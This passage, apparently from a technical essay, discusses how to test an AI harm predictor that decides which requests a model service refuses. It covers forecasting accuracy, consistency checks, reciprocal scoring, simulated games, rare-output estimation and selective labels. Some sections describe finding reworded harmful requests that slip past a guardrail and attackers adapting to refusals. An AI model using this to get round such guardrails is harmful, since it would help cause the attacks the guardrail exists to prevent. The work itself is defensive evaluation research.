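By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups' accuracy on them was nearly identical. It also reports no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the short-run results favor neither group's view of catastrophe.

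Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A harm predictor could get a good short-run score the same way, by giving low probabilities to nearly everything. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

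### From ordinary questions to catastrophic ones

There are good reasons to expect some skill to carry over. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so people who have been accurate tend to stay accurate. Much of that skill consists of general abilities, such as finding a suitable base rate, breaking a problem into parts and adjusting for new evidence. According to *Telling the Future*, the main advantage AI systems have over people is the ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. An estimate of the probability that a request will lead to an attack also consists largely of smaller estimates, such as how often plots fail, and the predictor can learn those from ordinary cases.

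If a predictor fails on ordinary low-probability questions, the company has a strong reason not to trust its harm estimates. Passing is weaker evidence that the estimates can be trusted, because a catastrophe may involve conditions that the ordinary questions never cover.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly fall, including epidemic cases and prices in hyperinflation. They tested about 30 models, asking for five points of a probability distribution instead of a single yes-or-no estimate. The more capable models projected the growth too far, so their upper estimates were much too high when it stopped. In a simulated strategy game, however, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds.

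A test with only yes-or-no questions at ordinary thresholds would have missed this. The tester can also ask about several thresholds for the same quantity, including extreme ones, and about how large an outbreak will be as well as whether one will occur.

The tester can also measure how well the predictor's skill carries over between fields where questions resolve. If the company tunes the predictor on questions about economics and accidents, the tester can hold back the questions about disease and cyberattacks and see how much the score drops on them. A large drop would be a bad sign for estimates about catastrophic attacks, which differ even more from the tuning questions. A small drop would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that skill carries over from common events to catastrophes.

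### One error about AI or many

Forecasts about AI have repeatedly been wrong. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks, and they expected an AI system to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than one did.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
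| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions were not independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give the four outcomes together a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the record would favor the experts by a factor of about 65. If one underestimate of that speed explains all four errors, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, and the record would favor the experts by a factor of only about 2 to 4. The truth is probably between these two cases, but closer to the second.

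Later forecasts only partly fit this reading. Most of the biology experts in the 2025 study expected capabilities to arrive after 2030, although at least one of those capabilities already had. But forecasters overestimated how much AI models would help novices in the laboratory. People may have underestimated how well the models perform on tests and overestimated what others can do with them. In a harm predictor, those errors would partly cancel at one stage of an attack and add up at another.

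Most of this evidence concerns people. AI forecasters learned from text that people wrote, so they may share the mistake. However, Merrill and colleagues found that capable models make the opposite error and extend growth too far. AI systems also tend to make large errors on the same questions. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between two models' squared errors on the same questions, for events after the models' training. Agreement among several AI systems about the pace of AI is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

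Many separate errors would suggest that forecasters are unreliable about new technology in general, while a single shared error would be less damning because correcting one belief could fix many forecasts. But until someone corrects it, every estimate that depends on the pace of AI, including the harm estimates, would be wrong in the same direction.

When many questions depend on the same condition, such as the pace of AI progress, the tester has far fewer independent observations than questions. Suppose 400 of the test questions concern attacks that AI systems make easier, and the predictor gives each a 0.5% chance because it expects slow progress. In a year of fast progress, the true figure would be 2.5%. If one year in five is fast, the right estimate is 0.9%, but in each slow year about two of the 400 questions would resolve yes, as the predictor expects. Adding 10,000 more questions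 in a slow year would make its estimates look even better without testing them in a fast year.

The tester should therefore treat all questions that depend on AI progress as one cluster, report its results separately, and repeat the test over several years. The predictor should also forecast AI progress directly, for example by estimating next year's benchmark scores. If those forecasts turn out too low, the tester has reason to doubt the related harm estimates before any attack occurs.

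## Checks that do not wait for the harm

When the company finishes a new predictor, none of the test questions has resolved. The tester can still check the predictor's estimates for contradictions, compare them with other forecasters' estimates, and try the predictor on events whose true probability can be measured.

### Contradictory estimates

If a predictor's probabilities contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever happens later. To find contradictions, the tester asks the predictor related questions in separate sessions, so that one answer can't influence the next.

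| Rule | Estimates that break it |
|---|---|
| An event can't be more probable than one that contains it | 2 in a million for a chemical attack, 1 in a million for any attack |
| A longer period can't have a lower probability | 3 in a million within two years, 2 in a million within five |
| The parts must add up to the whole | 0.4 in a million for a chemical attack, 0.5 for every other kind, 3 for any attack |
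| A chain of events must match its links | 1 in 1,000 that the user plans an attack, 1 in 100 that such a plan succeeds, 1 in a million for both |
| Rewording shouldn't matter | 1 in a million for a request, 1 in 50 million after someone reorders its sentences |

The tester can also compare the sum of many small estimates with the answer to a single question about the total. If the harm estimates for a year's answered requests add up to 0.1 attacks, the predictor should give about 0.1 when asked how many attacks that year's answers will contribute to. If it gives 2, the individual estimates are too low, the direct answer is too high, or both.

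### The betting loss

A language model rarely gives the same number twice, so the tester needs to separate serious contradictions from noise. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster.

They treat each probability as a price in a market. A bettor who moves the price of an event from F to p receives

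- ln(p/F) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The bettor moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. Whichever way the event turns out, the bettor loses on one trade, gains slightly more on the other, and ends up about 0.01 ahead. If a is the probability of the event and b the probability of its opposite, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

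- −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a failure if it is at least 0.01. By that standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks on opposites and on rewording.

In the study, language models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was strongest for a check on conditional probabilities, the fourth rule in the table. It was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, which makes that check a poor guide to accuracy. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

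Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to reduce what a bettor could win from their inconsistencies. The adjusted answers broke the consistency rules used in the adjustment less often, but they didn't reliably do better on other consistency rules or become more accurate. A company could therefore raise its consistency score without improving its harm estimates, so the tester should keep some of the checks secret.

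The limit of 0.01 is also far too lenient for harm estimates. Suppose the predictor puts the probability of an attack at one in a million and the probability of no attack at 99.9%. The second answer implies a risk of one in 1,000, a thousand times the first, but the guaranteed profit is only about 0.001, which is within the limit. For probabilities this low, the tester should set the limit as a ratio, for example by investigating any two answers that should agree but differ by more than a factor of two.

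Even a perfectly consistent predictor can be badly wrong. If it underestimates the probability of every kind of attack by a factor of a thousand, broader events still get higher estimates than the narrower events they include, and the probabilities of the parts still add up to the total. The check on chains is the most likely to expose this error, because it connects the low estimate to more probable events. If the predictor estimates that one in 1,000 such users plans an attack and that one in 100 plans succeeds, its estimate of the risk should be one in 100,000, not one in 100 million. The tester can then use proxy events to check some of the links.

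### AIRO's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models, provides real figures to check. Its launch ensemble in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute chose the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

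The dashboard's main forecasts are for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. (AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, which can qualify by the damage they cause instead of by deaths.) The published figure is the median of the four models' estimates. Here are the medians from 10 September 2026, with the differences between them.

| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause | Difference | Difference per year since the previous row |
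|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7% | 0.08% |

The estimates pass the simplest checks. They rise as the period gets longer, and the estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI is never higher than the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause.

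But the last column looks strange. It shows the risk from everything other than AI, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic. That risk is 0.03% in the first year, then averages about 0.18% a year until the end of 2030, six times as much. After 2030 it falls by half.

Rounding can't explain the jump. If rounding had distorted all four of the early figures as much as possible in the same direction, the risk would be 0.04% in the first year and 0.16% a year afterwards, which is still a fourfold increase.

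Two factors could account for some of the increase, but neither explains why the risk would fall by half after 2030. First, AIRO's narrower forecast covers catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause", so the remainder may include attacks by people who merely had help from an AI system, and those could become more likely as AI improves. Second, a pandemic that starts eleven months from now would probably take more than a month to kill a tenth of humanity.

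### Subtracting medians

The jump could also come from subtracting one median from another. Each of the four invented models below is perfectly consistent and predicts that the risk from other causes will stay the same every year.

| Model | AI, 12 months | Other causes, each year | Any cause, 12 months | AI, by end of 2030 | Any cause, by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.80% | 0.84% |
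| B | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2.00% | 2.04% |
| C | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| D | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.10% | 1.39% |
| Median | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.47% | 1.12% |

After rounding, the medians for AI and for any cause match AIRO's. Subtracting the AI median from the any-cause median gives the same sixfold jump, although none of the four models predicts any increase. The median for any cause by the end of 2030 is halfway between the estimates of model A, which attributes most of the risk to AI, and model D, which attributes most of it to other causes.

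The published medians therefore don't prove that any of AIRO's models contradicts itself. But the invented models produce this result only if their estimates of ordinary risks differ thirtyfold, which seems like a lot. AIRO's figures for AI-caused catastrophe also jump, from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030. Faster AI progress might justify some of that. The models might also give too low an answer when asked about the next twelve months, or too high an answer when asked about the next four years. One could find out by asking each model about each year separately and checking its answers before taking any median.

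Medians preserve order but not sums. If every model gives a larger event at least as high a probability as a smaller one, the medians will too, so AIRO would have passed the nesting check if every model did. Averages preserve both order and sums, but one very high estimate can dominate them. If the service combines several predictors, the tester should check each one.

AIRO's forecasts about AI progress allow another check. The forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that the capability index would reach a high value by March 2027, one that the model gave only a 25% chance of exceeding. A model's forecasts are inconsistent if they rise for fast progress but don't fall for slow progress, because together they must average to its overall forecast. If the factor averages 1.42 over the faster half of the possible outcomes, it must average 0.58 over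 the slower half.

### Reciprocal scoring

The consistency checks compare a forecaster only with itself. Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which scores forecasters against one another on questions that may take decades to resolve. An organizer randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two teams. Each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, and its score depends on how close it comes. The teams get their scores within days, even for a question about the next 25 years.

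The method should reward honesty because the teams can't confer. If team A expects team B to look hard for the right answer, A's best guess about B's median is A's own best estimate of the truth. The method fails if the teams can settle on the same number without thinking about the question. At the service, one in a million would be a tempting choice, since everyone knows it is the refusal threshold. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rules must make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

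A 2021 study, cited as evidence for the method, found that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores were highly correlated, at least in the short run. That is encouraging, but a correlation on questions that resolve soon can't establish that the two scores would also be correlated on questions about catastrophes.

Forecasters can also agree because they share a mistake. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of that year. The post lists this among cases where forecasters underestimated AI progress. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who all made that mistake would have given one another excellent scores.

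Reciprocal scoring can even discourage a forecaster from correcting a shared mistake. Suppose one specialist knows of a path to an attack that nobody else has considered. She puts the risk of a request at one in 10,000 but expects the other team to say one in a million. To get the best score, she should also say one in a million. The tester should therefore ask for both her own estimate and her prediction of the other team's. Karger and colleagues recommend pairing the questions this way, so that forecasters are also scored for accuracy if the outcome ever becomes known. The tester can then interview the forecasters whose two numbers are far apart.

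### Disagreement among AIRO's models

AIRO's models estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at between 1.5% (Opus 5) and 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median is 6%, so the other two estimates must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is well below them. A difference between developers doesn't explain the gap, because Anthropic also made Fable 5.1, whose estimate is at least three times that of Opus 5.

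The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2% on a similar question, close to Opus 5's estimate. When the institute asked the panel to assume different rates of AI progress, the median was 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress. AIRO's median is higher than the experts' median even for rapid progress.

The models learned from much of the same text and search the same web, where they may have found the panel's forecasts, so this split should not be counted as three independent votes against the fourth model and the panel. If their errors are as closely correlated as those of the models tested on Polymarket questions (0.62), the correction for clustered cases counts the four models as about 1.4 independent ones. This rough estimate suggests that a fifth similar model would add very little.

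Disagreement between predictors is more informative than agreement. Suppose two predictors with the same information estimate the probability of harm from a request at 0.4 in a million and 2 in a million. At least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than two, and the service would answer the request if it used the lower estimate but refuse it if it used the higher one. The tester can collect such cases and ask specialists to study them.

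### Replayed games

In a computer game, unlike a real war, a tester can replay the same situation many times to measure the true probability of an event. In Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight, the tester can save a game and rerun it from that point with different random numbers each time. If a city falls in 30 of 10,000 replays, its chance of falling is about 0.3%, so a forecast of 3% was about ten times too high.

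In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game after 60 turns and asked them to make predictions about seven later points, up to turn 270. On the yes-or-no questions, the average Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting.

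The models' estimates of unlikely outcomes were worse. For each civilization's treasury, a model estimated an amount that the treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below their estimated amounts. A harm predictor with the same error would estimate a 50% risk at 10%, and nothing suggests the error would be smaller for a risk of one in a million.

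Lee and colleagues scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game. They describe scoring against the frequency over many replays as future work. This would make the test much more useful for rare events, but the rarer the event, the more replays it needs. Measuring a probability to within 20% requires observing 96 events, which would take 96,000 replays for a probability of one in 1,000 and 96 million for one in a million.

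Computing time limits how many replays are practical. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger Freeciv test, used about 5,000 processor-hours for several thousand simulated runs. At that rate, the 96,000 replays would take roughly 60,000 processor-hours, which is feasible for a company, but the 96 million replays would take roughly 60 million processor-hours.

The game can also be used to test how well a predictor judges the effect of an action. Li, Yu and colleagues changed one thing in a saved game, such as the money in a civilization's treasury, and then ran the game with and without the change. Eleven language models predicted the difference. Most predicted better than chance whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they were poor at predicting by how much. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven scored below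 −0.3 in the main setting. They overreacted, changing their forecasts as much for a placebo edit, which had almost no effect, as for a real one.

This weakness matters for the 2026 guardrail design, which depends on how much risk an answer adds. A predictor that reacts to placebos would assign added risk to harmless answers. The evidence is mixed, because in a smaller test by Lee and colleagues, a placebo that changed only the wording of the question hardly affected the accuracy of Opus 4.5. The company could run its own version of this test with harmless answers that contain alarming words.

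Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players follow simple programs. An attacker would read the predictor's output and look for a request it will misjudge, but none of these players does. A bad result in the game is therefore stronger evidence against the predictor than a good result is for it. Karger and colleagues suggest using simulated worlds to train people to estimate probabilities below 1%, and the company could still use games to train its predictor in the same way.

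### Past events with hidden outcomes

Unlike Freeciv, history contains real catastrophes. If a model had read nothing written after 1990, the tester could ask it about attacks in the decades since and score its estimates immediately, because the outcomes are known. Astral Codex Ten calls removing modern knowledge from an AI the "dream experimental setup" for testing long-range forecasts.

It is difficult to keep the outcomes hidden from the model, and leaks distort the results even more when the events are rare than they do in ordinary forecasting tests. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions about past events that each had a 0.1% chance, and one of the events happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 0.1% every time gets a total logarithmic score of 7.9, where lower is better. A model that vaguely remembers the one event, and gives 50% to it and 0.1% to the rest, scores 1.7, so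 a single leak would make it look far better than the calibrated forecaster.

Testers can remove the names and dates from historical data, as Merrill and colleagues did in the study that found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. When they added the country and start date to the Covid-19 figures, the more capable models did better. This result doesn't show whether those models applied general knowledge of how epidemics end or remembered what happened in that country.

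In a more careful experiment, Merrill and colleagues used measles records from American states from 1928 to 1962 and added only a sentence identifying the numbers as cases of a communicable disease. That sentence couldn't reveal the outcome in a particular state and year, and it reduced the capable models' disadvantage without eliminating it. A tester can also add information in steps and check when the score suddenly improves. If it improves only when the name of the place is added, the model has probably memorized the outcome.

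Knowing the history doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that models nearly always identified the hyperinflation episodes in the data when asked directly. Yet one model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices, and its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high. A leak can therefore make a predictor look too good on a hidden-past test, but a bad score is still evidence against the predictor.

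Even with no leaks, there are few past catastrophes to ask about. The tester would also need many attacks that people planned but never carried out, or the model could score well by predicting that every plot succeeds.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models can produce rare events that are easy to count, because a program can run a model billions of times. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how to frame the problem of estimating the probability of a catastrophic output that is too rare to find by searching. The estimate is made for a given model, a source of inputs and a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs. The center hopes to make such estimates by analyzing a model's internal calculations. At the time of writing, its methods had not done better than *importance sampling*, an older technique.

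Importance sampling draws cases from a source where the event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and an altered version does so once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. If the original model is on average 100,000 times less likely to give those answers, each counts as 0.00001 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an unsafe model in this way to estimate how often a safer one gives a harmful answer to a given question.

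Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for estimating the probability that a small language model would rank a particular word or piece of a word as the most likely to come next. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the outputs to appear even once in ordinary sampling. The new methods all did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

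Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, which suits a guardrail. But the rule is undefined for an estimate of zero, which some methods often gave, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. Their own rule can score estimates of zero, and the user chooses how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates. Their new method often scored best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more.

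### Extending the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-step method for predicting from a small test how badly a model might behave once many more people use it.

1. Collect test requests from the same source as the requests the model will later receive.
2. For each request, measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. Even a model that nearly always refuses may have a small p.
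3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Here is a simplified example with a test of 1,000 requests, which uses two points instead of ten.

| How rare the request is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
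|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A straight line in the scores means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor, here by a third, each time the requests become ten times rarer. No request in the test had more than a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, but extending the line gives a forecast of about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000 requests. The reasoning resembles estimating large attacks from small ones, except that the tester can then collect the 100,000 requests and check the forecast.

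Jones, Tong and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used another model to write large sets of requests for harmful information, tested 100 to 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the tested requests instead of the worst ten, were too low 72% of the time.

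These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a large error at a refusal threshold. The average error was about a factor of 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some estimates must have been off by far more. Jones and colleagues note that with only ten points, the line depends heavily on which requests are in the test.

### From model outputs to attacks

The company could use the same approach to look for gaps in its guardrail. Suppose specialists write a request that the service should clearly refuse, and a program rewords it 1,000 times. The predictor gives every version a harm estimate above one in a million, so the service refuses them all. The tester can then extend the pattern of the ten lowest estimates to forecast whether any of 100,000 versions would get through. This would be a new use of the method, but the company could check the forecast by running all 100,000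 versions through the predictor.

The result would apply only to versions from that program. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and that people don't adapt to the model's refusals. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find a wording that the program would almost never produce.

Harm in the world is also much harder to recognize than a particular word in a model's output. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't currently know how to build a program that catches most catastrophic outputs and almost never flags a useful model. The service has the same problem, because whether an answer is dangerous depends partly on who receives it and what that person already knows.

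Accurate estimates of rare outputs show that a tester can estimate a probability without seeing the event, at least for a system the tester can inspect and rerun, but nobody can rerun an attacker's decisions. Measuring the model's outputs can help estimate one link in the chain to an attack, the chance that an answer gets someone past an obstacle, but not whether that person intends an attack, goes ahead with it or succeeds. In the earlier example with four links, knowing that link's probability exactly would reduce the largest possible error from a factor of sixteen to a factor of eight.

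## Refusing requests on a partly checked estimate

The company must decide which requests to refuse while most of the links between an answer and an attack remain unmeasured. Each refusal also removes some of the evidence that could have shown whether the decision was right.

### Selective labels

Nobody learns what a refused answer would have led to, so live data can test only the estimates below the refusal threshold. We would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the predictor had stopped 50 would-be attackers or 50 chemistry teachers.

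Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether the defendant returns for trial. If the judge detains the defendant, there is no outcome to record, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem far beyond criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

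In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. When the AI would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could use the repayment records to check who was right. But it had no such records for loans that officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the AI would have been right to approve them.

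Retraining a model only on accepted cases can make it much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an extreme example, which can be read as being about loans. Applicants belong to two groups, and all of them would repay, but the lender lends only to the smaller group, which is 10% of applicants. The model is too simple to give both groups a high chance of repaying. It would give both groups 50% if it were trained on everyone's outcomes. When it is trained only on the loans made, it becomes as confident as its settings allow that the small group will repay and the other 90% of applicants won't.

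A harm predictor that the company retrains on answered requests could go wrong in the same way. When an overestimate leads to a refusal, no outcome will ever correct it, though an attack may eventually expose an underestimate. The requests will also change, because people who are refused reword their questions or go elsewhere.

### Learning about refused requests

Lenders can solve the problem by approving some applicants they would normally reject. The statisticians Hand and Henley consider this the only robust remedy, according to *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring rejecting inference*. In *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik used data from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone, which made it possible to compare models built only on accepted cases with how all the applicants behaved.

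The service can't check its estimates for mass-casualty attacks by answering a random sample of the requests it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it would refuse 2,000 requests a year but answers 100 of them, chosen at random. If each carries a true risk of one in 1,000, those 100 answers add 0.1 expected attacks a year, as many as all the other answers combined. There is also a 90% chance that no attack follows, and the tester then learns almost nothing.

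Releasing a random sample of refused requests is more defensible when the potential harm is minor. For example, a company might have a separate rule for refusing requests that seem likely to contribute to a small online fraud. If the predictor's estimates are accurate, 500 released requests with an average predicted risk of 4% should lead to about 20 frauds. Finding only five would suggest that the predictor overestimates the risk of refused requests about fourfold. Some people would still lose money, so somebody outside the company should approve the release, and the company should compensate the victims.

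A tester can also use differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge's records include outcomes for defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and both *The Selective Labels Problem* and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) use such differences. The company could create them by randomly assigning requests to a strict or a lenient version of its fraud rule. Suppose the strict version refuses 6,000 more requests, and the lenient version's answers contribute to 60 more frauds. Because the two sets of requests are alike on average, the strict version must have refused about 5,940 more harmless requests, or 99 for each fraud it prevented. The tester doesn't need to know which requests were harmless. D'Amour explains this reasoning in his commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The comparison fails for catastrophic attacks, since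 both versions will probably have none and the lenient one will look better only because it refuses less.

For catastrophic harms, having experts review refused requests is safer than answering some to see what happens. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' judgments in place of missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. The company could have three specialists separately read 300 refused requests, mixed with answered ones so that they don't know which is which. If all three consider 240 of the refused requests harmless, the company is probably refusing too much. But the specialists can judge only what an answer would make possible. They have little more information than the predictor about who is asking, and they may make the same mistakes.

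The company can also run a second predictor that scores every request but blocks nothing. If the second predictor would have refused requests that the service answered, the tester can check whether any harm followed. If it would have answered 1,000 of the 2,000 requests that the service refused, the tester has no outcomes to check for those requests. Under the method that D'Amour describes, the tester then considers both extremes, in which none or all of the unobserved cases turn out badly. For the service, that gives a range from 0 to 1,000 contributions to attacks, which is too wide to be useful.

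Valdrighi and colleagues narrow such a range by setting upper and lower limits on each refused case's probability, then training the model against the worst case within those limits. In their lending experiment, the results closely matched those of a model trained on every outcome. If specialists were confident that none of the 1,000 requests had a risk above one in 10,000, answering them all would add at most 0.1 expected attacks. That figure depends entirely on the specialists' limit, which nobody has checked against actual outcomes.

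But some proxy events can still be observed after a refusal. A user who was planning an attack had started before the service refused to help, so an outside body with access to court records could count how many refused users are later charged with planning one. If four of 2,000 are, compared with none in a sample of 20,000 users who got answers, the predictor is probably detecting dangerous intent. Later stages of an attack are harder to compare, because the refusal itself may have made someone give up.

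### A safety margin on the threshold

The company can allow for errors that the tests haven't ruled out by lowering the refusal threshold:

- refusal threshold = tolerated risk / largest plausible underestimate

If the tests rule out underestimates larger than thirtyfold and the company tolerates a risk of one in a million, it should refuse requests with estimates above about one in 30 million.

Choosing the factor of 30 takes some extrapolation, since ordinary questions can't test estimates that low. If events the predictor rates at 5% happen as often as stated, those rated at 0.5% happen 1.5 times as often, and those rated at 0.05% happen 2.25 times as often, the error grows by half with each tenfold drop in the estimate. If that pattern continues, estimates of one in a million are 6.7 times too low. Lowering the threshold from one in a million to one in 6.7 million wouldn't be enough,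 because estimates there are about 9.4 times too low. A threshold of about one in 10 million would be low enough, because the predictor underestimates tenfold there, making the actual probability about one in a million. The pattern may not continue so far below the tested range, so a cautious company might triple the factor from 10 to 30.

A margin protects against errors that affect similar requests in a similar way, but not against the predictor completely misreading one dangerous request and rating it at one in a billion. If the panel that resolves the harm predicate would trace only half of the real contributions, the threshold must also be halved, to one in 60 million.

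The margin adds one refusal for each request whose estimate lies between the old threshold and the new one. Here are two hypothetical predictors, each scoring 10 million requests.

| Harm estimate | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in a million | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Between 1 in 30 million and 1 in a million | 3,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Below 1 in 30 million | 9,995,000 | 8,498,000 |

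Without a margin, either predictor leads to 2,000 refusals. With the margin, A leads to 5,000 refusals, or 0.05% of all requests, while B leads to refusals of about 15%. Nearly all the refused requests are legitimate, since even a request rated at one in a million almost never contributes to an attack. Specialists could read the 3,000 requests in the middle row for predictor A and release the harmless ones, but B would leave far too many to read.

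For predictor B, though, live data can help show whether the margin is necessary. If the 1.5 million estimates in the middle row average one in 10 million, they imply 0.15 attacks a year. If they are all thirty times too low, the true rate is 4.5 a year, and the chance of a year without an attack is only about 1%. A year without an attack before the company lowers the threshold would therefore be good evidence against so large an error across the whole row, provided that investigators would have traced any attacks by then. For predictor A, the same error would add only about 0.009 attacks a year, which is too few to detect from any record, but the margin would cause few extra refusals.

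*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes evaluations that assign a penalty to decisions as well as to outcomes. The company does this implicitly whenever it sets a threshold. A threshold of one in a million means accepting up to a million refusals to prevent one attack. If the estimates turn out to be right, a threshold of one in 30 million means accepting up to 30 million refusals. The company has a commercial reason to pay for better tests, because they would let it use a smaller margin and refuse fewer customers.

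### The most alarming plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead build caution into the estimate itself. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it will underestimate the danger whenever the correct member is among the few with high estimates. It can't underestimate the danger if it acts on the highest estimate.

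In practice some theories are much less plausible than others, and a committee that listened to every one of them would forbid everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude the least plausible theories:

1. Give each theory a starting weight for how plausible it is before any data.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the data that followed, and rescale the weights to add up to 100%.
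3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
4. Use the highest harm estimate among the theories that remain.

Here is an invented example for one request.

| Theory | Weight | Weight as a share of the total so far | Estimated risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
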